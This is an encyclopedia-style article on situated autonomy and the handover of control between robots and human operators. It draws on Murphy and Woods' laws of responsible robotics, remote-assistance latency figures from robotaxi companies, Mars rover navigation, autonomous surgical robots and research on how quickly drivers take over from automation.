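# Situated autonomy and the handover of control between robots and human operators

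## What is situated autonomy, and what is handed over?

Situated autonomy is a robot's authority to act by itself in situations where it is better informed or more capable than its operator, the person who directs, supervises or can take over the machine. The idea comes from the study of human–robot interaction and goes together with the transfer of control, or handover, in which the robot or the person passes a decision, or direct control over movement, to the other. Designers of cars, aircraft, planetary rovers, and surgical and rescue robots have to deal with both, because their machines often sense and react faster than their operators but also misread scenes that a person would understand at a glance. Robin Murphy, a rescue roboticist at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, a specialist in automation safety at Ohio State University, joined the two ideas in a 2009 essay in the magazine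 *IEEE Intelligent Systems*.

Murphy and Woods give the bomb-disposal robot as their extreme case. A person drives it from a distance (teleoperation) and bears full responsibility for its safety, working through a screen and poor controls. Because of latency, the delay in signals between robot and operator, the operator sees an old picture and the robot receives commands late. The operator may also be tired, overloaded or under high stress. If a track slips and the robot begins to tip, it has no authority to make even a reflex movement, so it waits for a command from someone who may be looking elsewhere. Murphy and Woods compare this with an astronaut on another planet who must ask mission control for permission to duck.

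Murphy and Woods were puzzled because the remedy was decades old. Since the 1960s engineers have known how to build guarded motion, in which a person drives while onboard software blocks dangerous movements, such as a collision, excessive speed or a move across a set boundary. The operator can override the block with an explicit order, for example to make the robot push against an obstacle. By the late 1980s roboticists had packaged the technique as reactive behaviours, which tie a sensor reading directly to a movement, something like a reflex. Even a cheap Roomba vacuum cleaner detects stairs, yet in 2009 many expensive commercial robots had no comparable protection. Murphy and Woods suspect that money is the main reason. Reactive behaviours need extra sensors, and customers, whom they call "wildly overconfident", seldom expect the trouble that would justify the price.

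### The three laws of responsible robotics

Murphy and Woods framed their proposal as a reply to Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer whose three laws of robotics had, in their view, shaped what the public expects of robots. Both sets of laws are paraphrased below.

| | Asimov | Murphy and Woods |
|---|---|---|
| First law | A robot may not injure people, or let them come to harm by doing nothing. | People may not deploy a robot unless the whole human–robot work system meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. |
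| Second law | A robot must obey human orders, except those that conflict with the first law. | A robot must respond to people in the way that suits their roles. |
| Third law | A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the first two laws. | A robot must have enough situated autonomy to protect itself, provided that the protection allows a smooth transfer of control to other agents and respects the first two laws. |

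The biggest change is that Murphy and Woods make the people who deploy a robot responsible for safety, whereas Asimov made the robot responsible. They draw on the distinction between functional and operational morality in *Moral Machines*, by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. Functional morality, which underlies Asimov's stories, assumes that a robot has enough agency and understanding to make moral decisions. Operational morality links whatever a robot does, or fails to do, to the decisions, assumptions and investments of the people who designed, bought, deployed and handled it. Murphy and Woods build on operational morality, and they expect the links to human decisions to remain however far robot autonomy advances.

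They support this partly with the limits of the robots of their day, which could not reliably recognise a human being or hold an open-ended conversation. The point about conversation, at least, is now out of date. Their other argument has held up better. People make decisions expecting that somebody may ask them to explain themselves, and others then judge whether the explanation is good enough. A robot would have to take part in that exchange itself to count as a moral agent, and better perception alone would not be enough.

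IEEE Computer Society's *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016), published in the same magazine seven years later, puts the alternative laws in the same class as Asimov's because both assume a robot that can make moral decisions, while in reality the interdependence of human and machine grounds those decisions. This objection seems wrong about the first alternative law, which gives the robot nothing to decide. It is stronger against the second, for which Murphy and Woods imagine a robot that ignores a hacker completely, or that answers an order beyond the speaker's authority by politely asking for confirmation from a superior. Such a robot has to sort people by their standing, on the spot. Designers could fix the sorting rules beforehand, which would keep the morality operational, but they would then have to foresee the roles and circumstances, and Murphy and Woods insist that surprises are practically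 certain. The two papers disagree less about interdependence than the objection suggests, since Murphy and Woods also treat robot and person as one joint system.

The third law matters most for handover. Its stated purpose is only the robot's own survival, but it also requires a smooth transfer of control, which is a demanding condition. A bomb-disposal robot without reflexes breaks the law, and so does a robot with excellent reflexes whose designers provided no way to pass control to anyone else. In Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), Woods said that nobody wants a robot to drive off a ledge unless a human needs it to. The robot should therefore stop at the edge by itself, and the appropriate person should be able to take control smoothly and send it over. Jeremy Hsu's *Science Fiction's Robotics Laws Need Reality Check* makes the same point with a Mars rover at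 a cliff.

Murphy and Woods never define situated autonomy formally or say how much of it is "sufficient". They come closest in a parenthesis that asks designers to identify when the robot is "better informed or more capable" than the human because of "latency, sensing, and so on". Latency favours the robot because a distant person acts on old information. Sensing favours it because the robot may measure something that the operator cannot see or feel. They do not specify what else "and so on" covers.

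Murphy and Woods give no measure of how much better informed the robot must be, and no rule for cases where the robot senses more but the person understands more. They also set no time limit for completing a transfer successfully. They define "smooth" only by contrast with the "bumpy" transfers that have contributed to automation failures.

The hardest question left open is who judges, in the moment, which party is better informed. Murphy and Woods describe the robots of their day as literal-minded, unable to tell whether their model of the world matches the world they are in. Such a robot cannot establish that it is better informed than the operator, because its software may not distinguish situations in which it is wrong from those in which it is right. This is probably why Murphy and Woods give the task to designers, who are to settle it in advance.

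Murphy and Woods are more specific about the transfer of control. A disruption, an impasse or an opportunity may prompt it, whether already present or only anticipated. They say designers should identify the classes of situations that demand a transfer and build it into the roles of robot and operator. A person might take over one specialised part of a mission before conditions strain the robot's limits, or might step in during an emergency. Decades of human-factors research, including work on supervisors who lose awareness of what an automatic system is doing, can inform the design. Murphy and Woods also accept that a person cannot always take control. A pilot, for example, may have no right to override some of the software that keeps an aircraft within safe limits. Such software protects passengers as well as the aircraft, so situated autonomy in their usage covers more than the self-protection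 their law mentions.

Murphy and Woods offer all of this as a proposal to stimulate debate, and they base it on field experience, not an experiment. Murphy told Hsu that transfer of control was a problem "over and over again", and she had watched operators get into difficulty with robots and drones at Disaster City, a training ground for rescuers at Texas A&M. Woods had earlier named a rule after her, the (Robin) Murphy's Law of Autonomy: a deployed robot will fall short of its intended autonomy, and the shortfall will expose how little anyone planned for coordination with people. They also note the irony that extra autonomy makes the handover problem larger, because a robot with more authority has to take part in more sophisticated coordination with people.

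### Ability, authority and responsibility

"Who is in control?" can mean several things. *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation* (Beller, Flemisch and colleagues) treats ability, authority, control and responsibility as the four cornerstone concepts for designing systems in which people and machines cooperate. Ability is the capacity to do the task well enough. Decision authority is the right to decide what is done. Control is the actual steering, and responsibility means having to answer for the result.

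In the bomb-disposal case, ability is separated from authority and responsibility. With a tilt sensor and a simple reflex, the robot would be able to save itself, but it has no authority to do so. The operator has all the authority but, on a delayed link, very little ability. The operator also has all the responsibility, and must answer for a fall that no human could have prevented in the time available. Situated autonomy addresses the mismatch between ability and authority by giving authority, in a limited class of situations, to whichever party is able to act. It does not move responsibility to the robot. Murphy and Woods expect that after an accident, people will see the robot as a device and look for whoever set it up wrongly or failed to stop it.

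A person can hold a role without performing it, as some drivers do. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the "levels" of self-driving, someone who switches on adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road is neglecting the role of driver but still has it. Inattention doesn't transfer the role, even though nobody is watching the road.

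Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* that whether the human must have final authority over the automation depends on context. Many engineers would settle the allocation by always giving the human final authority. Murphy and Woods reach a position similar to Inagaki and Sheridan's through their second law, under which a person's role determines how much say they have.

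A handover may also transfer less control than it seems to. A remote operator who takes the joystick controls the robot directly. In remote assistance, the operator only makes a decision, such as telling a halted robot to pass an obstacle on the left, and the robot continues to control its own wheels. This places very different demands on the communication link and the operator than direct control does.

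### Who gives, who takes

Lu and de Winter, at Delft University of Technology, sort transfers of control in automated driving into four types, based on who initiates the change and who is in control afterwards. These types apply to robots generally.

| Direction | Who starts it | Who controls afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot gives | Robot | Person | A car nears roadworks beyond its capabilities and issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control. |
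| Robot takes | Robot | Robot | A car steers itself to the roadside after its driver stops responding. |
| Person gives | Person | Robot | Mission controllers let a rover cross safe ground by itself. |
| Person takes | Person | Person | A rescue worker switches to manual driving before a narrow gap. |

Each direction poses a different problem. When the person takes control, they have at least chosen the moment. When the robot hands control over, the person may be unprepared and the robot may have little time left. When the robot takes control, it raises the question of consent, which is why this direction causes the most argument. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* adds a third test, whether the transition is required or optional, which gives six types. This test is useful because a driver who switches on the automation out of boredom can wait if the switch fails, but a driver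 whose car has run out of road it can handle has to take over at once.

The same framework divides driving into steering, speed control and monitoring, and counts a change in who performs any of them as a transition. A driver can therefore take back the steering while the car keeps control of the speed. Monitoring can also pass between driver and car without any change in who controls the car, and the car's movement won't show it.

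Engineers who worked on undersea manipulators in the 1970s also distinguished between trading control and sharing it. Under traded control, one party gives the other complete charge of a task. An operator might record a string of commands for taking a nut off a bolt, press a button to let the computer run the arm, then pull on the control stick to take the arm back. Under shared control, the person and the computer work on the same task at the same time, and the computer lightens the person's work or extends what the person can do. Guarded motion is shared control because the operator chooses the direction and speed while the software removes the dangerous options. Trading has a definite moment of handover, when the transfer can go badly. Sharing largely avoids that moment but makes it harder to tell afterwards whether the person or the computer decided on a particular movement.

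### Levels of automation

Autonomy is often summarised as a number. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced a ten-step scale of automation. At the bottom, the person does everything. In the middle, the computer picks an action and carries it out if the person approves, and one step higher it acts unless the person stops it in time. At the top, it decides and acts alone, and also decides whether to tell anyone. The SAE International scale for cars runs from Level 0, no driving automation, through driver assistance, partial, conditional and high automation to Level 5, full automation. The important boundary for handover is between Levels 3 and 4. The joint ISO edition of the scale, which is technically equivalent, is *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021). It gives the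 Level 3 example of a feature that drives in dense motorway traffic but relies on a person as the fallback. Its Level 4 example drives within a mapped-off city centre and provides its own fallback.

In 2012 a task force advising the US Department of Defense attacked the whole habit. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* has a section under the heading "Defining Levels of Autonomy is Not Useful". Sheridan's levels, the task force argued, were a vocabulary for describing the state of interaction at a given time. Military planners had misread them as a ladder of development on which a whole vehicle occupies one rung. But a mission consists of many functions, some running at once, and each can have its own division of labour between human and computer at any moment. A drone might follow its waypoints automatically while a person points the camera and another person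 decides what the pictures mean. One number for the aircraft does not tell anyone which of those decisions the machine may make. In a briefing on its work, the Defense Science Board recommended that the department abandon the effort to define levels altogether. (Murphy worked on the report, so it is not independent support for her 2009 essay.)

The criticism applies less to the SAE scale than to the way people talk about it. The standard assigns a level to whichever feature is engaged at the time, and one car may offer several features at different levels. A more awkward limit is that the scale leaves out automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control, so a car with excellent versions of both and a car with neither can both be at Level 0. SAE International excludes these systems because they intervene only for a moment and do not change the driver's role. Yet they are some of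 the clearest cases of situated autonomy on the road, since the machine acts because it is faster than the driver and then withdraws.

Nobody has produced an obvious replacement for the SAE levels. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use them. They found that the shared terms make communication more efficient, but that the levels do not match what their audiences understand and need. They want the taxonomy revised, but concede that a clearly better one is hard to propose. A number may be good enough for marketing and regulation, but it is too coarse for deciding who should act at a given moment.

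Woods told Hsu that NASA's controllers delegate more to a robot when the risk is low and tighten the limits within which it may act alone when something unusual happens. He likened this to parents who mark out a safe area for children to explore. In the bomb-disposal case, by contrast, the robot most needs to act by itself when something unusual happens. The two cases differ in how much time is available. A rover in strange terrain can usually stop and wait for Earth, whereas a robot that has begun to tip over has to move before its operator has seen the picture.

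## When is the robot better placed to decide than its operator?

Designers can compare the time left before something goes wrong with the time a person needs to help. Engineers usually credit machines with lower latency, better sensing, greater speed, and more power, meaning force and fine control over it. These advantages are real, but people tend to claim them for whole robots when they hold only for particular tasks.

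### The timing test

A person at a distance can prevent harm only if

time to harm > detection + signal to the person + human decision + signal back + actuation

Detection time is how long the robot or the person takes to notice the problem, and actuation time is how long the brakes, wheels or arm take to respond. If a response through the operator would take longer than the time available, the operator's skill makes no difference, and the response can come in time only if the robot acts by itself.

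A vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards an obstacle 25 metres ahead. Suppose the operator is already watching and decides in one second, hard braking slows the vehicle by 7 metres per second every second, and detecting the obstacle and applying the brakes take no time.

| Who reacts | Delay | Distance travelled before braking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onboard software | 0.1 s | 1.5 m | Stops with about 7 m to spare |
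| Operator, 150 ms each way | 1.3 s | 19.5 m | Hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s |
| Operator, 250 ms each way | 1.5 s | 22.5 m | Hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s |

Of the 19.5 m lost, 15 m comes from the second the operator takes to respond and 4.5 m from signal delay, so even with a perfect link the operator would respond much later than the software. One second is also optimistic, since people who have to take over from a machine often need several.

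The two signal delays in the table are the median one-way delays that Waymo, the robotaxi company, reported for its assistance centres in the United States and abroad. They became public because Senator Edward Markey questioned the industry about its remote staff. Aurora (2026) and six other companies replied by letter, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey combined the letters with later correspondence in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

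| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US centres), 250 ms (centres abroad) | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to operator, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not given | Not given |

The timing test gives little support to the argument by Markey's office that every millisecond counts when a driverless car is suddenly in danger. If a collision is one second away, the human decision alone uses up that second, so cutting the latency from 250 to 150 ms would not prevent the collision. Waymo makes much the same point in its letter, saying that requests to its staff are not meant for real-time collision avoidance and that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The car keeps driving in the meantime and usually resolves the question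 itself before the answer arrives. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, and none of them watches a particular car. The car alone must therefore detect any problem, and if it fails to, no assistant gets involved.

Latency matters more because it can make advice stale. An operator may approve a path that was clear when the camera recorded it but is blocked by the time the approval arrives. All the companies say that the onboard system would reject unsafe advice, and Waymo points to a video in which one of its cars delays a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist is about to enter the path. Markey's office replies with a case from the National Transportation Safety Board, which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. The office wonders whether a slow link was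 to blame but offers no evidence. Even if the link was fast, the case weakens the companies' claim, because the onboard system did not catch the assistant's mistake.

When a car has already stopped, a delay of a few hundred milliseconds hardly matters. Motional says that its vehicles usually request help while stationary or moving very slowly. It also says that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but account for about 6% now, after the vehicles got better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These are shares, so the total number of interactions may have risen or fallen. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff step in.

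### Steering through a delay

In remote assistance the delay occurs once per answer, but in teleoperation it affects every correction, because the operator is responding to an old picture and the next one does not yet show the result. In the 1960s William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan at MIT found that people operating a remote arm with a delay gave up continuous control and instead made a small movement, waited to see the result, and moved again. This works well for an arm on a bench, but a car in traffic can't wait between movements.

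A textbook model gives the limits. Let *x* be the vehicle's distance from its intended line, and suppose that the operator corrects in proportion to the error visible after a delay τ:

d*x*/d*t* = −*k* · *x*(*t* − τ)

Here *k* measures how strongly the operator corrects. The vehicle returns smoothly to the line only if *k*τ is at most about 0.37. Above that it overshoots and weaves, and above about 1.57 each swing is wider than the last. With a delay of 150 ms each way, τ is 0.3 s and *k* can be at most about 1.2 per second. With 250 ms each way, the limit falls to about 0.7, so the operator has to correct 40% more gently to avoid weaving. The operator's reaction time lengthens τ further, but a skilled operator who anticipates the vehicle's movement does better than the model predicts.

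*A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) used a similarly simple controller in place of the operator in simulation, then tested real people because such a controller cannot predict or adapt. On the wireless link in those trials, commands took about 100 ms to reach the vehicle and the return signal took 300 ms. The experimenters also lengthened the command delay to 300, 400 and 500 ms. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) recorded participants' brain activity while they steered a mobile robot along a set route at six delays from zero to 500 ms. These ranges are realistic for the industry, since Waymo's figures imply a round trip of 300 to 500 ms.

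A faster network would remove only part of this delay. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) drove a Kia Soul remotely over a 5G network. A signal's round trip across the network took 47 ms on average, but 202 ms passed between an event in front of the camera and its appearance on the operator's screen. Most of the delay therefore came from capturing, compressing and displaying the video. The steering was still mostly accurate and responsive. Delays can also be much longer than the average. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) cites earlier work that found the slowest transmissions on commercial 5G networks highly variable, and May Mobility's worst case is at least three and a half times its usual figure.

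Markey's office cites a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous, and it concedes that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. A single threshold for driving is also doubtful, because the danger depends on speed. Tesla and Waymo both make the delay tolerable by keeping the car slow. Tesla lets a remote operator take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and then caps the speed at 10 mph. At 10 mph, a car travels less than 6 m during a 1.3 s delay, compared with 19.5 m in the example above. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, and says that nobody has used it outside training.

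A link can also fail outright. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes a veterinarian who operated on a pig's gallbladder through two robot arms. During a 32.5-minute robotic phase, the feedback from the patient's side stalled for 3.7 minutes and the team had to restart the software. People were present in the operating room in case anything went wrong. A robot with nobody nearby needs at least enough authority to hold still safely.

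### Mars

Signal delay rules out direct control of a rover on Mars from Earth. The planets are between about 55 and 400 million kilometres apart, so a radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes each way. NASA's rover Perseverance moves at only about 4 cm per second, but it would still travel about 15 m during the shortest round trip of a signal and more than 100 m during the longest. In practice the wait is longer, because controllers normally send instructions about once per Martian day and the results return later through orbiting spacecraft.

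Perseverance therefore works out the details of a drive by itself. Its navigation software, AutoNav, builds a three-dimensional map from pairs of camera images, compares possible paths and picks a way around rocks while the rover is moving. Verma and colleagues reported in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (2023) that AutoNav evaluated 88% of the 17.7 km that the rover drove in its first Martian year. The older rover Opportunity drove 2.4 km that way in 14 years. Perseverance's longest stretch without human review was 699.9 m. In December 2025 NASA said that more than 90% of the rover's whole journey had been autonomous. The rover can also choose some rocks for its instruments to examine, using criteria that scientists set in advance.

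The 90% figure measures distance, so it slightly overstates the rover's role. People decide where the rover is going and why, which areas it must avoid, which rocks to drill and which samples to keep. These decisions involve little driving, but most of the mission's purpose depends on them. They can also wait a day, since the rover is safe when it stands still. In December 2025 NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had a generative AI model plan the waypoints for two drives. But the model did this on Earth, where engineers could check the commands before sending them, so signal delay was not the reason for delegating the work.

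AutoNav is limited by what it can measure. Stereo images show the shape of the ground much better than they show whether sand will bear a wheel, and a faster onboard computer would not correct the resulting errors.

### Sensing

A remote operator seldom has raw data that the robot lacks, because nearly everything on the screen comes from the robot's sensors. Zoox says its remote staff see what the vehicle's sensors detect, including sounds, and its planned actions. They contribute a better understanding of the scene. But the robot can use measurements that no screen conveys well, such as exact distances, its own tilt or the force on a gripper.

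In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) wanted a robot to learn from surgeons who use ordinary hand-held instruments, so they clipped a small sensor unit to the instrument's shaft. Software that located the shaft from the endoscope's video alone had a median error of 10.7 mm, while the sensors measured the instrument's insertion depth to within about 1.4 mm. The two figures describe slightly different quantities, but the gap is large, and it matters for an organ as small as a rabbit's appendix.

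They also found that the robot's own sensors have latency. In the first version of the unit, depth readings arrived 349 ms late but angle readings only about 25 ms late, so the data combined an old depth with a current direction. Correcting each delay separately halved the depth error. In simulation, the robot lifted the appendix in 81% of attempts with the correction and 19% without it. A designer who assumes that onboard data are current could make the same mistake as an operator relying on delayed video.

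More cameras also help, though the evidence is limited. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) reports that SRT-H, a robot system for gallbladder surgery, succeeded in seven of nine trials without its wrist cameras. The full system succeeded on all eight gallbladders in its main test. But the nine trials are a small sample and covered three tasks, while the main test covered the whole sequence, so the results don't show how much the wrist cameras help.

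### Power and precision

A robot can hold a heavy load without tiring and move more finely and steadily than a human hand. In surgery, precision matters most. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* describes robots that steady instruments against the tremor of the surgeon's hand, including for work inside the eye, while the surgeon keeps authority over planning, decisions and emergency takeover. A robot that filters out tremor controls force better than the surgeon, but it does not make the decisions. Precision is therefore a weaker reason than latency to give a robot decision authority, because a person can often use the robot's precision and still decide what to do.

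The argument for letting the robot decide is stronger when it makes the whole movement. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, early experiments in rejoining soft tissue showed that a supervised autonomous robot could match or surpass experts in precision and consistency. Most commercial surgical robots still have no autonomy. Even the humanoid robots that removed a pig's gallbladder in 2026 were controlled by people, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026).

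SRT-H (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to go further. The robot performed only one part of the operation, a 17-step sequence of placing clips on the duct and the artery and cutting between them. It completed this without human intervention on all eight pig gallbladders tested, which were outside the animal's body and had not been used in training.

The system in *SRT-H* (2025) has two layers. A high-level model uses recent endoscope images to generate a plain-language instruction, such as to grab the gallbladder, and a low-level model turns that instruction and the camera images into movements. The high-level model also checks whether something has gone wrong. If it has, the model replaces the task instruction with a correction, such as to move the left gripper closer. To teach the system to make these corrections, the researchers deliberately put the robot into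 bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and then demonstrated how to recover. Videos on the project page show the robot recovering after it aims a clip at both tubes at once.

Because the corrections are ordinary sentences, a surgeon can speak one and the robot can act on it. This transfers very little control, since the surgeon changes one movement without taking over the arms. In the eight trials, however, the corrections came from the high-level model. The 100% success rate is therefore useful evidence of how well the robot recovers from its own errors, but the trials did not test how well surgeons can correct it by voice in an emergency.

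*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the work from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the high-level model chose the right next step 97% of the time and correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but picked the right correction out of 18 only 70% of the time. The complete success rate therefore depended on small mistakes being harmless and on the robot having another chance, which it usually does in isolated tissue. A living patient bleeds and breathes, and the robot can't try again after cutting the wrong tube. People still loaded the clips and changed the tools.

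The Chinese University of Hong Kong announced in *The surgeon's third hand* (2025) that its robot had carried out several surgical tasks in a live animal using only visual input. Yee and colleagues went on to remove the appendix in live rabbits with a current that cuts tissue. The robot's software could request the current, but the request had to pass five checks, including an interlock controlled by an operator. They also found that the versions of the software that copied the surgeon's recorded movements most closely tended to behave less safely when they ran the robot in simulation, so accuracy on recordings is evidently a poor reason to trust a robot with force.

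### Speed

Robots react quickly when the reaction is simple. The 0.1 s in the vehicle example is a reasonable assumption for software that brakes when a sensor detects an obstacle, but not for robots in general. SRT-H's high-level model issues a new instruction only every three seconds, and its low-level model plans about two seconds of movement at a time. A surgeon who sees blood will often react sooner. The rabbit robot carries out about 0.6 s of movement before it plans again, and its arms then take another fraction of a second to respond.

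Surgical robots don't move faster either. SRT-H took nearly 41% longer than an expert surgeon, although it moved the instruments less and more smoothly. The rabbit robot's controller limited its instruments to 50 mm per second, while the surgeon's fastest recorded movements reached 110 mm per second. A company or researcher who says that a robot is faster than a person may mean that it notices, decides or moves sooner, but the robot has an advantage in the timing test only if it is faster over all three steps combined.

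### Fast and wrong

The main objection is that the robot may be wrong about which situation it is in. The timing test shows when a person is too slow to help, but not whether the robot will do the right thing. If a fast robot misreads the scene, it does the wrong thing before anyone can intervene.

Yee and colleagues ran into this problem when operating on live rabbits. Their software was supposed to recognise the phase of the operation from the video, but this failed with the endoscope used on the animals, so the surgeon selected the phase instead. With that help the robot completed three of four appendectomies, even though it could not tell which phase it was in.

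The need for speed is a better reason to let a robot act on reflex than to let it choose its own goals. To brake or hold still, the robot needs only a few measurements, and a false alarm often does little harm. Choosing a goal requires reading the whole scene correctly, and there is usually time to ask someone.

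## How quickly and how well can a person take over?

The one-second response in the braking example is for an operator who is already watching the road. Someone who is reading when the car issues a takeover request must notice the request, look up, understand the scene, choose a response, act, and then bring the car back to a steady course. Most of the measurements come from experiments on Level 3 driving, in which drivers may do other things but must take over when the car requests it.

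Researchers usually summarise the process as takeover time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines this as the time from the takeover request to the driver's first conscious input, which is turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or moving the brake pedal by more than 10%. It doesn't include the time the driver then needs to steady the car.

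### From the alarm to the first input

The form of the alarm affects how soon people notice it. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues, people watching a video took 2.42 s on average to respond to a visual request, and 1.88 s when a vibration accompanied it.

Putting the driver's hands back on the wheel is seldom the main difficulty. Some researchers stop timing at that point, but Liang and colleagues report that the time to get physically ready hardly changes between scenarios, probably because the movement is largely a reflex. The time needed to understand the scene varies more. Körber and colleagues gave young drivers the same kind of alarm in light and heavy traffic, and the mean takeover time rose from 2.58 s in light traffic to 3.52 s in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 s. Older drivers did about as well in that experiment, but in another, where people had been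 reading, they took 4.33 s and younger drivers took 3.61 s.

The driver then has to choose. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, studied drivers whose car suggests what to do, for instance to overtake or to avoid a collision. They asked 315 people to rate the gains and losses from following or ignoring such suggestions, then scored each choice as

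expected gain = *p* · (gain if the suggestion is right) + (1 − *p*) · (gain if it is wrong)

where *p* is the accuracy of the car's suggestions. In a simulator, drivers with more than 3.5 s to decide came close to the choice with the highest score. With less time they fell back on simple, cautious decisions, such as always avoiding the other car whatever the system suggested. The score reflects what drivers value, so 3.5 s is not a safety limit, and in a real emergency always avoiding the other car may be a sound policy. But a driver who reacts within two seconds has probably not weighed up the alternatives.

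### Why the average is a poor guide

Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of takeover time in 2019. The study means averaged 2.72 s but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s. Much of the spread comes from differences in urgency, traffic and what the driver was doing beforehand. Real cars have given different results from simulators, with an average of 1.14 s across 1,143 takeovers recorded by four vehicle manufacturers. The people in such records are usually test drivers whose job is to watch the road, so the lower average is a poor guide to how quickly customers watching films would take over.

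Takeover times are also right-skewed. Most people respond within a few seconds of each other, but a minority takes far longer. Suppose times follow a log-normal curve, a common model for skewed data, with a mean of 2.72 s and a standard deviation of about half the mean, as in many of the experiments. The median would then be 2.4 s, one driver in twenty would need more than 5.5 s, and one in a hundred would need more than 7.7 s. If a designer allowed exactly the mean time, about 40% of drivers would not have touched the controls when it ran out.

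The slowest drivers take even longer when the takeover is not urgent. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 s. Some of the slow drivers may have seen no reason to hurry, but a car cannot determine in advance whether a driver who has not responded after ten seconds is finishing a sentence or has fallen asleep.

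### How much warning to give

The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the moment the machine can no longer cope. Experimenters often set it at 7 s for distracted drivers. Liang and colleagues cite two studies that found this too short. In one, drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation, and the other found that 7 s would not suit most drivers in real takeovers. The budgets recommended in the experiments they tabulate range from 5 to 15 s.

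They propose building the budget from two parts:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer covers errors in the prediction and gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre without panic. In the studies with usable figures, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6.0 s after an average takeover time of 2.65 s, so most of the budget came after the driver's first input. One research team tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 s and found that 4 s was the shortest that kept collisions below its chosen rate. In the log-normal example, about a third of drivers with a 7 s budget would have less than 4 s left when they first acted.

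People also use some of the extra time they get. When Wu and colleagues lengthened the time budget from 3 to 7 to 11 s, the mean takeover time rose from 2.07 to 2.98 to 3.47 s, although it fell back to 3.08 s at 15 s. The budget therefore affects takeover time, so a car cannot rely on a fixed value for each driver when setting it.

A time budget can also be too long. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which the outcome improves as the budget grows beyond the time the driver needs, reaches a peak and then slowly declines. A driver who gets an early request may glance up, see an ordinary road and ignore the request as a false alarm. The suitable budget also depends on speed. In one study, 7 s was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

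Nobody has yet measured the whole U-shaped curve, and the evidence is stronger for the harm of very short time budgets than for the harm of long ones. Several experiments show that very short budgets produce harsh braking, poor control or crashes. For long budgets, the cited studies mostly find that safety stops improving and convenience suffers. Preferences also differ, and in one study older drivers preferred 45 s to 15 s. The main argument against long warnings is that drivers may learn to disregard them, which an experiment with a few takeovers per person can hardly test.

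Often the car cannot give the driver much warning. At 120 km/h it covers 233 m in 7 s, so to give 7 s of warning it has to recognise the problem from that distance. It can do this easily for the end of a mapped area, but not for a fallen ladder. When an aircraft's autopilot disconnects abruptly, the pilot gets no warning time at all. A car can gain time by slowing down, since the same 233 m lasts 10.5 s at 80 km/h.

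### After the person has control

Danger can continue after the driver first touches the brake. Wang and Zhou's dataset, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. The cars had Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Each record contains 20 seconds of video and vehicle data, centred on the moment the system disengaged.

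Unlike in the simulator experiments, drivers supervising the system started most of these takeovers themselves, without a takeover request, so the data give no takeover times to compare with the 2.72 s. Wang and Zhou's main analysis covered 6,206 takeovers in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle, and excluded planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights. When the driver braked or steered, that action came before the system disengaged in 65.6% of cases, typically by less than a tenth of a second. The data do not identify the cause of every disengagement.

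The main safety measure is time-to-collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, time-to-collision reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision curve reached its minimum about 1.2 s after disengagement. The median conflict took about 2.1 s to resolve, and roughly a quarter had not resolved within five seconds.

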